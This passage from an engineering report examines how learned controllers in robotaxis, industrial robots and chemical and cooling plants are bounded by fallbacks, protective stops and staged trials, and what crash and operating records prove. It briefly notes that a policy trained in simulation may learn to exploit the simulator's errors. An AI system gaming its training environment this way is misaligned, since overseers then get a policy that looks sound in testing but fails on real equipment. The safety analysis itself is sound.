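Tesla is the most prominent maker on the other side. In October 2025 its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, argued publicly for a single network that turns camera images into driving commands. He said engineers can't write down everything a good driver considers. For example, a driver deciding whether to steer around a deep puddle by briefly using the oncoming lane has to consider how far they can see and how deep the water looks, among other things. He also said a conventional stack loses information wherever one program passes a summary to the next. A perception program might report a pedestrian's position and speed but leave out that the pedestrian is looking at a phone.

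Wayve, a British developer of learned driving software, has made the related argument that hand-written rules and detailed maps are costly to extend to new cities. These arguments are good reasons not to use a rule-based stack to drive, and NVIDIA seems to accept them. Kani told Quartz that the cars have to work all over the world without city-by-city mapping. The arguments are weaker against a rule-based stack that only brakes, since a program can detect a solid object 20 metres ahead without being able to interpret puddles.

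In August 2025, Elon Musk objected to radar and lidar on the grounds that extra sensors make a car less safe, because when they disagree with the cameras the software has to choose between them. Two driving stacks create the same problem. Whenever they disagree, the car may follow the wrong one, and an overly cautious fallback that brakes hard for a shadow can cause a rear-end collision. Sha's effort model also supports the objection, because a firm with a fixed budget makes each program worse by paying for two.

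Simplex answers the objection only if the rule for choosing is fixed in advance and the fallback is small. If the monitor always overrides the learned controller when the car is about to leave the recoverable states, and never interferes otherwise, the car doesn't have to weigh one controller against the other. Musk has a fair point about cars that run two full driving stacks and compare their paths for safety and comfort. But a maker with a single network has to show by some other means how often the network is confidently wrong, which is hard to do with scenario tests.

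### Why a robot's safety function sits outside its policy

Industrial robots have used a simpler kind of fallback for decades. When a person opens a gate or steps into a scanner's field, the robot makes a protective stop, after which it can resume its program. (A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing the red button.) Depending on the design, the robot brakes under control and keeps its motors powered, brakes and then loses power, or loses power immediately.

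The main international rules are in ISO 10218, whose current edition replaced the 2011 one in 2025. One part covers the robot itself and the other covers the finished application, including the tool, the workpiece and the surroundings. The new edition includes most of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier document on people and robots sharing a space, and gives more detailed requirements for safety functions. It also uses the term "collaborative application" instead of "collaborative robot", since an arm that is safe around people on its own can be dangerous when it holds a sharp tool.

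Robot makers rate safety functions such as the protective stop by how rarely they fail dangerously. Performance level d, a common requirement, means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers can show this for a circuit with two channels that check each other, because they know the failure rates of its parts. For a neural network they would have to rely on testing, and showing such a rate with 95% confidence takes about three million hours without a dangerous failure. That would take one robot running day and night over 340 years, or a hundred robots about three and a half years, if nobody retrained the network during the test.

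Engineers usually leave the learned policy out of the safety function. A certified scanner detects a person, a certified controller decides whether to stop, and a certified circuit stops the motors, regardless of the policy's output. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes actions, and a separate mechanism determines whether they reach the motors. The firm can then replace the policy every week without repeating the safety argument for the stop, as long as the new policy can't move the robot faster or with a heavier load than the stop allows for.

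The separation must also exist inside the computer. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs on time. All About Circuits reports that one configuration of NVIDIA's safety system for robots divides the computer into isolated virtual machines, so that safety-critical functions run apart from the general AI software.

A protective stop makes a robot safe but interrupts its work. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), two of them at Siemens, note in their survey *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* that over-cautious stops reduce efficiency. If a policy moves the robot close enough to people to trigger 40 stops in an eight-hour shift, and the robot resumes by itself after 15 seconds each time, it loses ten minutes. If somebody has to restart it and that takes two minutes each time, it loses 80 minutes, a sixth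 of the shift. Even with a certified stop to keep people safe, the plant still has to estimate how much an unpredictable policy will cost in lost production.

### Speed and separation monitoring

A fence keeps people safe but also keeps them from working beside the robot. Under speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how close a person is, and the robot must slow down or stop before the gap gets too small. The minimum gap is the distance that the person and the robot can cover between them before the robot is at rest, plus allowances:

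S = vₕ × (Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣ × Tᵣ + B + A

Here vₕ is the person's speed, vᵣ the robot's, Tᵣ the reaction time of the sensors and controller, Tₛ the time the robot takes to stop, B the distance it travels while stopping, and A an allowance for measurement error and for an arm reaching past the sensor. Designers normally assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second unless they measure it. For a robot moving at 1 metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, a stopping distance of 0.15 metres and allowances of 0.2 metres,

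S = 1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 m

Most of the distance allows for the person, who keeps walking until the robot has stopped. A slower sensor that adds a tenth of a second to the reaction time therefore increases the distance by 0.26 metres, which is more than the robot's whole stopping distance.

If the robot has already slowed to 0.25 metres per second, and from that speed stops in 0.1 seconds and 0.02 metres, the required gap between it and a person shrinks to about 0.57 metres. The robot can then keep working slowly with someone nearby, where a single fixed limit would have stopped it.

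The formula doesn't depend on the policy. It needs only the robot's top speed and its worst stopping performance, which engineers can measure, so it works well for learned controllers. But because it leaves out the policy, it can go wrong when the policy picks up a heavier part than anyone planned for, which lengthens the stop. The calculation also doesn't cover objects the robot releases, so a robot can keep the required distance and still drop a pan of hot oil.

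### Robots that fall when they stop

A protective stop works only if the robot is safe once it has stopped. An arm bolted to the floor can lock its brakes and stay where it is. A robot that balances on two legs or two wheels stays upright only because its controller keeps correcting its balance, so it falls if it loses power.

If such a robot is 1.7 metres tall and takes a second to hit the floor, the person has 1.1 seconds to walk towards it, and the robot can land up to 1.7 metres from where it stood. Under the same formula, the required gap grows from 1.09 metres to 1.76 + 0.1 + 1.7 + 0.2 = 3.76 metres, so a person in a narrow aisle between shelves may have nowhere safe to stand.

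Keeping the power on doesn't fully solve the problem either. A walking robot that has to halt may need another step or two to avoid toppling, and it must keep its balance while kneeling or sitting down. The controller that keeps it upright is then part of the safety function. If that controller is learned, engineers can no longer put the certified function outside the policy, which made the arm an easy case. They could give the robot a verified balance controller as a fallback, as in Simplex, but a robot that trips may reach a state from which that controller can't recover within a fraction of a second of tripping.

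Four-legged robots are easier to stop safely than two-legged ones. The software interface for Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, offers one stop that cuts motor power immediately and another that has the robot sit down first, which an operator can choose when there is time. In the first commercial deployments of Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot, Agility Robotics used the older approach of keeping people out of the robot's work area.

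ISO is preparing a standard, ISO 25785-1, on the safety of industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability. ISO approved the project in 2025, and its standards often take about three years, so the text is still a draft. Until ISO publishes it, makers of humanoid robots have no agreed test to pass. They can use parts of ISO 10218, but they have to justify their own definition of a safe state, and cautious buyers will probably ask for a fence around the robot.

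### Learning inside Spot's controller

Boston Dynamics limits its learned controller in another way. Its robot Spot has long walked using model predictive control, which replans the robot's movements many times a second. This system was weakest at choosing how to step on awkward ground. Engineers had written the rules for those choices by hand, and each rule they added for a new kind of slip could disrupt the robot's behaviour in other situations.

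*Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how Boston Dynamics trained a neural network in simulation to make these choices. The network sets inputs to the model predictive controller, which still works out the movements. Boston Dynamics tested the policies in many simulated runs and then on real robots before it shipped the software to customers. One of the main gains was better footing on slippery ground. The approach follows the same pattern as Gu's tuned PID controller, but on a much harder problem.

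Under this arrangement, the network can choose a bad step but cannot send the motors an arbitrary command, and engineers who know the old controller can still interpret much of what the robot does. The robot can still fall if the network chooses steps badly enough. The restriction may also reduce the robot's speed. In early 2025 the RAI Institute, a research organisation close to Boston Dynamics, had a learned policy drive Spot's joints directly and reached 5.2 metres per second, more than three times the product's normal top speed of 1.6. Some of that difference is unrelated to the controller, because a firm has other reasons to keep a 30-kilogram machine at walking pace around people. Still, customers got a policy that works through a controller the maker already knew, rather than the fastest policy anyone had trained for the robot.

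### What the readiness survey found

Robotic foundation models are a newer type of policy and much less bounded than Spot's. They train on data from many tasks and often many robots, and most take instructions in ordinary language. Kube and colleagues drew up 149 criteria to assess how ready these models are for industry, under eleven headings such as safety, real-time performance and cost. They applied the criteria to 324 models that can handle objects.

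Of the 324 models in the survey, the best, Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 12% of the criteria. Only eleven models (3.4%) met at least one criterion on safety and compliance, and 4.9% met at least one on real-time performance. About three quarters met at least one on adaptability, which is what researchers in the field compete on. The survey found material relevant to the criterion on reacting safely in real time in 81% of the papers, but only one model met that criterion.

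A language model, GPT-5.1, made all 48,276 judgements, one criterion at a time, with instructions to answer no when the evidence was unclear. Kube and colleagues compared its answers with an expert's on three of the 324 models. GPT-5.1 wrongly credited a model in 1.9% of the cases where the expert said no, and missed 22.6% of the cases where the expert said yes. Because the expert said no far more often than yes, the two kinds of error were about equal in number. GPT-5.1 credited 32 criteria across the three models and the expert credited 31, and both credited Gemini Robotics 1.5 with 18 out of 149. Kube and colleagues read the scores as a cautious lower bound, but these totals don't show that the scores are too low. Three models are also a small sample, and GPT-5.1 and the expert each credited only one safety criterion across them, both for the same model.

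A low score also doesn't mean that a model is dangerous. The survey graded research papers, and a paper about a policy has little reason to describe a certified stop that someone else will add. The criteria cover the surrounding equipment as well as the model, so papers could have earned credit for describing such a stop, but almost none did. A factory that wants to run one of these policies on a fixed arm can supply the missing protection itself, with a scanner and a stopping distance. For a humanoid, it would also need a safe way to stop the robot.

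## Staged trials in working plants

A protective stop limits the harm a learned policy can do, but a plant must still test whether the policy works on real equipment. Plants usually do this with a staged trial, giving the controller authority step by step, with the option to halt at any step. Heating, cooling and chemical processes suit this method because they change slowly, so an operator who disagrees with a control action often has minutes to take over.

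### What each stage adds

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists six steps: tests on scenarios kept out of training, stress tests in a simulator, replay in a digital copy of the system, shadow mode, a limited release with guardrails, and full deployment once the firm has tested its monitoring and rollback. Industrial plants often add a period in which the controller only advises operators.

A policy can fail in simulation without doing damage, so engineers can expose it to faults that operators would never stage in a working plant. But a policy trained in simulation may have learned to exploit errors in the simulator.

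In shadow mode, the policy receives live sensor data and logs what it would have done, while the existing controller runs the plant. This exposes missing readings, wrong units and actions that an operator finds absurd, but it can't show what the policy's actions would have led to. Suppose a policy would let a tank cool from 70 °C to 66 °C at noon. The existing controller keeps the tank at 70 °C, so the policy still receives a reading of 70 °C at one o'clock, and the engineers never learn what it would have done at 66 °C. A policy whose errors compound can therefore look sound in shadow mode for months.

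At the advice stage, operators carry out the suggestions they accept. The plant now responds to the policy's choices, but because operators reject the worst ones, the results may be better than the policy would achieve alone. Under supervised control, the policy acts directly while an operator watches and can take over. Letting the policy run on its own mainly makes the trial longer, so that it covers changes of season, equipment wear, maintenance shutdowns and nights when no expert is watching.

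### From advice to control in Google's data centres

In 2016 Google used a learned system to advise the operators who cool its data centres. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks that predicted a data centre's energy efficiency from the readings of thousands of sensors. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would keep the plant within its operating limits. In live tests, the energy used for cooling fell by up to 40%. The published evidence is a chart of one typical day, which shows efficiency worsening again as soon as the recommendations stop.

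Operators learned some useful practices from the advice, such as spreading the load over more machines. But they told the developers that following it took too much effort and supervision, so Google let the system act directly, as Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes, the system predicts the energy use of many possible actions and discards any that it has low confidence in or that break the operators' limits. It sends the best remaining action to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against separate limits, a check that still works if the first one has a bug.

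If the system breaks a limit anyway, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also leave AI control at any time, which returns the plant to the old fixed rules without sudden changes.

Gamble and Gao say that Google confined the system to a narrower operating range for safety and reliability, which reduced the energy savings. They are unusually open about this trade-off, but they don't say how much was lost. The difference between 40% in 2016 and about 30% in 2018 doesn't measure the loss, because the first is a best result from tests and the second is an average against past performance. Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured, which suggests that it gave up the savings because it didn't yet have enough evidence to support a wider range.

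Savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao credit the growth in training data, from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. But their chart runs from September to July, and one of the system's successes was using winter weather to produce colder water. Without a comparison with the old rules in the same weather, an outsider can't tell how much of the rise came from learning.

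### Alternate days in two commercial buildings

Google and the equipment maker Trane later compared a learned controller with Trane's fixed rules at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*). The learned controller and the rules ran the cooling plant on alternate days for three months at each site. The researchers left out the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. At the site for which they give details, it kept sensor readings within their limits about as often as the rules did.

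The alternation also tested the fallback controller, because staff and software switched back to the fixed rules dozens of times. In a trial without alternation, nobody uses the fallback if everything goes perfectly.

Luo and colleagues also tested each new model before it took control. Early models predicted energy use well but didn't account for the effect of the actions they were meant to choose, because the records came from old rules that had nearly always made the same choices. (Vannella and colleagues suspected the same problem in their antenna data.) The usual error score didn't reveal this problem, so the engineers changed one setting at a time, for example from two chillers to one when demand was low, and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change that cooling experts and past data suggested. They combined the results for a few dozen such relationships into a score,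 which became the main factor in deciding whether to release a model.

The controller had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. Facility managers could tell whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable one in advance. The limits they wrote sometimes conflicted, leaving no permitted action. When that happened, or when the controller exceeded a limit by too much, the fixed rules took over.

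Even good behaviour could look like a fault. A limit of 45 °F applied to the main supply sensor, but a chiller's own sensor sometimes read 2 °F higher. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which kept the supply at 45 °F. An operator who saw only the setpoint would have thought the controller was breaking the limit. If a technician then recalibrated the chiller's sensor, 47 °F really would be too warm until the controller adjusted.

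The system retrained its model every day, so the policy at the end of the three months differed from the one at the start. These trials are therefore evidence for regular retraining within limits more than for any particular policy.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* counts the Trane trials as two experiments. Both went well but, as far as the survey could establish, did not lead to lasting use. The survey also doesn't count the data-centre system as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar. This classification matters less here than the lack of lasting use, because the system is a learned controller either way.

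### A distillation column at Yokkaichi

A learned controller went from trial to routine use at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, which was part of JSR until April 2022, and it purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves on one distillation column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Neither PID control nor the plant's more advanced controllers could do this.

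Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports a talk about the project at a 2026 conference. Yokogawa, the control-system maker that supplied the algorithm, held the conference and sponsored the article. The speaker, Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS, said the company did not want to replace conventional control where it already worked well. The project's results therefore compare a learned controller with manual control, and don't show whether it would beat a well-tuned PID loop.

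The project began in August 2020 with a government subsidy. Yokogawa trained the controller on a simulator of the plant, and the two companies then checked it in stages described in Yokogawa (2022). They used past operating data to check whether its control was stable and how it responded to problems. On live data, they also checked whether the product met its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the controller's instructions. JSR assessed the system's safety, and the companies planned their response to a malfunction before handing over control.

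Control Global adds that the engineers went back to training if the controller's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. Operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and typing the ones they accepted into the control system. Sakura said this long review helped them understand and trust the model.

The controller set the valves itself only after that. It worked within rule-based limits, and the plant kept its existing alarms and its interlocks, which prevent an operation unless certain conditions hold. The controller ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any product outside specification.

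Nobody took over from the AI during the 35 days, but some operators apparently wanted to. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say they had no worries beforehand, because the plant has separate safety equipment and they could return to normal control. But during the trial, one of them took several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Six months of reviewing its advice had not made its behaviour familiar. Since nobody took over, someone evidently told the callers to let it run.

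The trial continued after a maintenance shutdown and lasted almost a year in all. Outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and the column used 40% less steam than under manual control. ENEOS formally adopted the controller in March 2023 (Yokogawa, 2023). Sakura said in 2026 that the controller had been in use for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

Yokogawa's 2023 announcement says the same model could remain in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown, but its later account says a new, more stable version started up in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both may be true if the old model still worked and Yokogawa replaced it anyway. In that case, the 35 days are evidence about a version the plant no longer uses, and the long record comes from its replacement.

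Yokogawa has since installed several coordinated controllers of this kind at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, again in phases. Oilfield Technology's *Aramco and Yokogawa achieve a major milestone* reports initial reductions of 10% to 15% in the use of steam and of amine, the chemical that removes acid gases, and of about 5% in power use. In October 2025 the companies were still evaluating the system in detail, according to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025).

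### Stable but disappointing in Darmstadt

The university engineers who ran the heating network at the ETA Research Factory got stable operation by limiting the policy's choices. The boiler and the two gas engines can each run at any temperature setting within a range, but Lademann and colleagues report that the engineers limited each to off and two fixed settings, based on the old rules. For three hours after a gas engine started, the software also prevented the policy from switching it off, because the manufacturer specifies an average run of at least that long. This very simple form of pre-shielding requires a clock but no model of the plant.

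When the rule-based fallback controller stepped in, the learned controller resumed automatically once the buffer tank was back within its temperature limits. The plant ran stably with these restrictions. But costs were higher and the water was colder, and the learned controller also lost the energy efficiency advantage it had in simulation, as the table shows.

| Measure | Rules, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rules, real plant | Learned, real plant |
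|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Average equipment run | 15.6 h | 4.4 h | 11.2 h | 10.8 h |
| CO₂ per kWh | 266 g | 242 g | 280 g | 276 g |
| Reward per day | −20 | −15 | −32 | −99 |

The last row is the average daily reward, over 90 days in simulation and three on the plant. It is negative because it adds up costs and penalties. From simulation to the plant, the daily penalty grew by about half under the rules and more than sixfold under the learned controller. The real runs started from different conditions, which can distort a three-day total, though probably not by that much.

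Over a two-day check, the calibrated simulator's energy totals were within 5% of the measured value for gas and 6% for electricity. However, several calibrated values were at the edge of the range the engineers allowed, which Lademann and colleagues take as a sign of remaining errors in the model or the measurements. A simulator can evidently predict energy totals closely and still be poorly suited to training a policy.

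The coarser actions may have ruled out better ones, but nobody measured how much this reduced performance. Lademann and colleagues think the policy failed to exploit changing electricity prices mainly because it received no forecasts and its training probably gave too little weight to later savings.

The paper describes no period of shadow running or advice between the simulator and the plant. Shadow running would not have revealed the cold water, because the old rules would have kept the tanks warm. But an operator reading the log would probably have noticed that the policy never used the second gas engine.

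### How much a successful trial proves

A trial tests a controller only in the conditions that occur during the trial. The 35 days at Yokkaichi all fell in winter, and about 70% of trials that long would miss a fault that appears on average once every 100 days. The longer test covered every season, but still included only the disturbances that occurred during it.

A trial can show that a controller saves energy but leave the size of the saving uncertain. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran a learned controller and a model predictive controller for a month each in an occupied house in Indiana. The learned controller saved 20.9% of heating energy compared with a constant thermostat setting, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 38.3%. The model predictive controller saved 18.1%,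 so a month each was too short to show which was better. The learned controller also kept the house cooler, and the occupants reported discomfort three times, so some of the saving may have come from heating the house less than they wanted.

Testing a new controller in a small part of a site first is safer, but it can exaggerate the savings. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, simulate a building in which a new controller heats one quarter of the floor area and the old one heats the rest. Over five cold days, the new controller appears to save $1.83, or 18%, mostly by keeping its quarter cooler. But heat flows into that quarter from the other rooms, which therefore cost $1.21 more to heat. The true saving is 62 cents, about 1.5% of the building's bill. Of 80 papers on trials in commercial buildings, 46 covered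 only part of a building, and none of those explicitly accounted for this heat flow in their reported savings.

In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 104 papers on trials in homes and commercial buildings. They judged that 71% of the trials used methods that may give unreliable estimates. In the rest, savings averaged 13% in commercial buildings and 16% in homes, with longer trials given more weight. Google's alternate-day trials showed savings of 9% and 13%, no higher than the commercial average, whereas the 30% from its data centres is more than twice that average. Data centres differ from offices, but part of the gap probably comes from the weaker comparison behind the data-centre figure. Only 13 of the 104 papers reported the costs of installing, running and maintaining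 the controller or discussed related difficulties, so most don't give a buyer the costs to weigh against the savings.

The review could cover only published trials, and firms have little reason to announce the ones they abandon. If ten firms try a learned controller and only the two that succeed announce it, an outsider sees two successes and no failures. Nobody seems to have counted the abandoned trials, so the true success rate is unknown. The accounts of the Google and Yokkaichi trials also come mainly from companies that built, sold or used the controllers.

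University groups have more reason to publish a disappointing result. Mulayim and colleagues report that their first plan was unworkable and they had to change the algorithm. In *Supplementary Material*, Lademann, Clement and colleagues (2026) published data online from the simulated and real runs in Darmstadt, along with results for two rival controllers, so other engineers can check the comparison.

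Even a long and honestly reported record applies mainly to the plant where it was collected. Staff at Yokkaichi want to use the algorithm next in polymerisation, the step that turns butadiene into rubber, and they expect it to be difficult despite their success with the column.

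## Operating records and how much they prove

A fleet of cars running the same software gathers experience much faster than a single chemical plant. By the end of June 2026, the robotaxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. This record comes from real roads, so it avoids the doubts about simulators, and it can show that a fleet crashes less often than human drivers do. It is much weaker evidence of how the cars will behave in a new situation or after the next software release.

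### What an accident-free record proves

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a fatal crash. If fatal crashes happen independently of each other at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn). With 95% confidence, the firm can rule out any rate at which a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. The limit lies where

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n

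No events in n miles therefore puts the rate below about 3/n. (The same rule gives the three million failure-free hours that a neural network would need to reach performance level d in a robot.)

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, worked out what this means for automated cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so

n = 3 ÷ (1.09/100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

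A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take twelve and a half years to drive about 275 million miles. Even that would show only that the firm's cars are probably no worse than human drivers. Showing that they cause 20% fewer deaths takes about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 55 deaths and the better fleet about 44. Over a much shorter distance, the difference could easily be due to chance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before a car goes on sale.

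*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's model and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo assume a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The 3/n rule doesn't use that curve, so the objection doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure. That figure assumes no deaths. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million.

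Testing a fleet against human drivers takes far fewer miles for more common events. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives RAND's other rates for human drivers, including 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet could show that it matches that rate by driving 1.6 million miles without a crash.

The rule assumes that the future resembles the past. In a mailing-list discussion of RAND's figures, Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, added that the miles count only if the cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. The software must also stay the same, because a new version may have a different rate. The events must be independent too. If an earthquake would stop every car in a city at once, the number of earthquakes the fleet has been through matters, and its mileage is almost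 irrelevant.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The rates in the table are per million miles. Waymo shows its confidence intervals only as bars on charts, but readers can approximate them from the crash counts by treating the human rate as exact.

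| Outcome | Waymo rate | Human rate | Waymo crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

These reductions are too large to be chance, so any serious doubt has to be about the human benchmark. Waymo bases it on police reports of crashes in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the benchmark's injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be smaller but still about 74%.

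The best outside check comes from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund. Its researchers took the crash reports that companies must file with the federal regulator, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, and kept those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower than theirs, close to Waymo's own figure.

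IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 71% below it in Los Angeles, but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but that figure covers different years and different kinds of crash from the IIHS one. Waymo also gives extra weight to busy districts, where people crash more, which may account for some of the gap.

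IIHS criticized the data more than the cars. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Harkey also noted that human drivers can be drunk, drowsy or distracted, which makes them an easy standard to beat. Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. A related objection is that Waymo's cars are newer than most. A study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addresses this. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent models and 92% fewer than drivers in general. Another objection is that robotaxis often drive with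 nobody inside to hurt. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes.

Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, so it does not publish one separately. Its total is now almost exactly the 275 million miles in RAND's estimate, but that estimate applies only if there are no deaths, and RAND's death rate covers all American roads, including freeways.

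Waymo's mix of crash types also differs from the human benchmark, so an insurer who knew only the 82% average would expect the wrong mix of claims. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the human ones.

### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

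On 2 October 2023, a pedestrian fell under a robotaxi during a collision in San Francisco. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, then a unit of General Motors. It stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, according to a consent order from NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator.

Cruise had designed its cars to reduce risk and disruption after a collision, which could mean pulling over out of traffic. This fallback is usually sensible, but in this case it caused some of the harm. NHTSA's closing summary quotes Cruise's explanation that a car might pull over when it should stay still, for example after hitting someone who was low on the ground in its path.

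All 950 of Cruise's driverless cars had the defect, and the recall filing lists the affected software as dating from October 2021 to October 2023. According to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Under the 3/n rule, a firm would need 30 million to 300 million miles without such a collision to rule out a fault that rare. A fleet that had driven 10 million miles would have had a 37% to 90% chance of never having such a collision.

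The incident also exposed a weakness in such records, which is that they depend on companies to describe their worst incidents fully. Cruise showed NHTSA a video of the whole event, but its first written report left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles withdrew the company's licence, and Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*, reports that Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty and had to submit a plan to improve its reporting.

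### School buses and one software release

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved. Neither the feature nor the change was obviously dangerous alone, and Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with this release.

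Waymo distributed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known case followed on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a news report from Atlanta. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that the fleet had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week. From this mileage, which Waymo offers as evidence of safety, NHTSA concluded that the filmed incident was probably not the only one.

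If Waymo is right that the fault never appeared before, the first 100 million miles would have put the fault's rate below about 3 per 100 million miles. Waymo then received 12 citations over roughly nine weeks, or 18 million miles, which is about 67 per 100 million. This was more than 20 times the old bound because the software had changed. None of these events involved a collision, so the crash comparison doesn't include them.

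Waymo updated every car between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), school authorities in Texas had asked it to suspend service, but it declined because it believed the fix was enough. The Austin school district disagreed, writing in a letter quoted by Government Technology that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required".

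On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus that was loading children, then asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus, so the car did no worse than the drivers around it. But the recall had changed the car's software, and the remote assistant made this error.

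In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it had counted came after the update, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. The fix may well have made the fault rarer without removing it. The faulty release ran for about two months, while the period since the fix is much longer and the fleet has grown. If there had been 20 incidents in the first 8 weeks and 25 in the next 50 (invented figures), most would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate had fallen by 80%. NHTSA has not published the counts. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

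### Eight hundred cars in one power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day. But a car that could not determine whether to go would stop and request confirmation from a remote assistant. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages.

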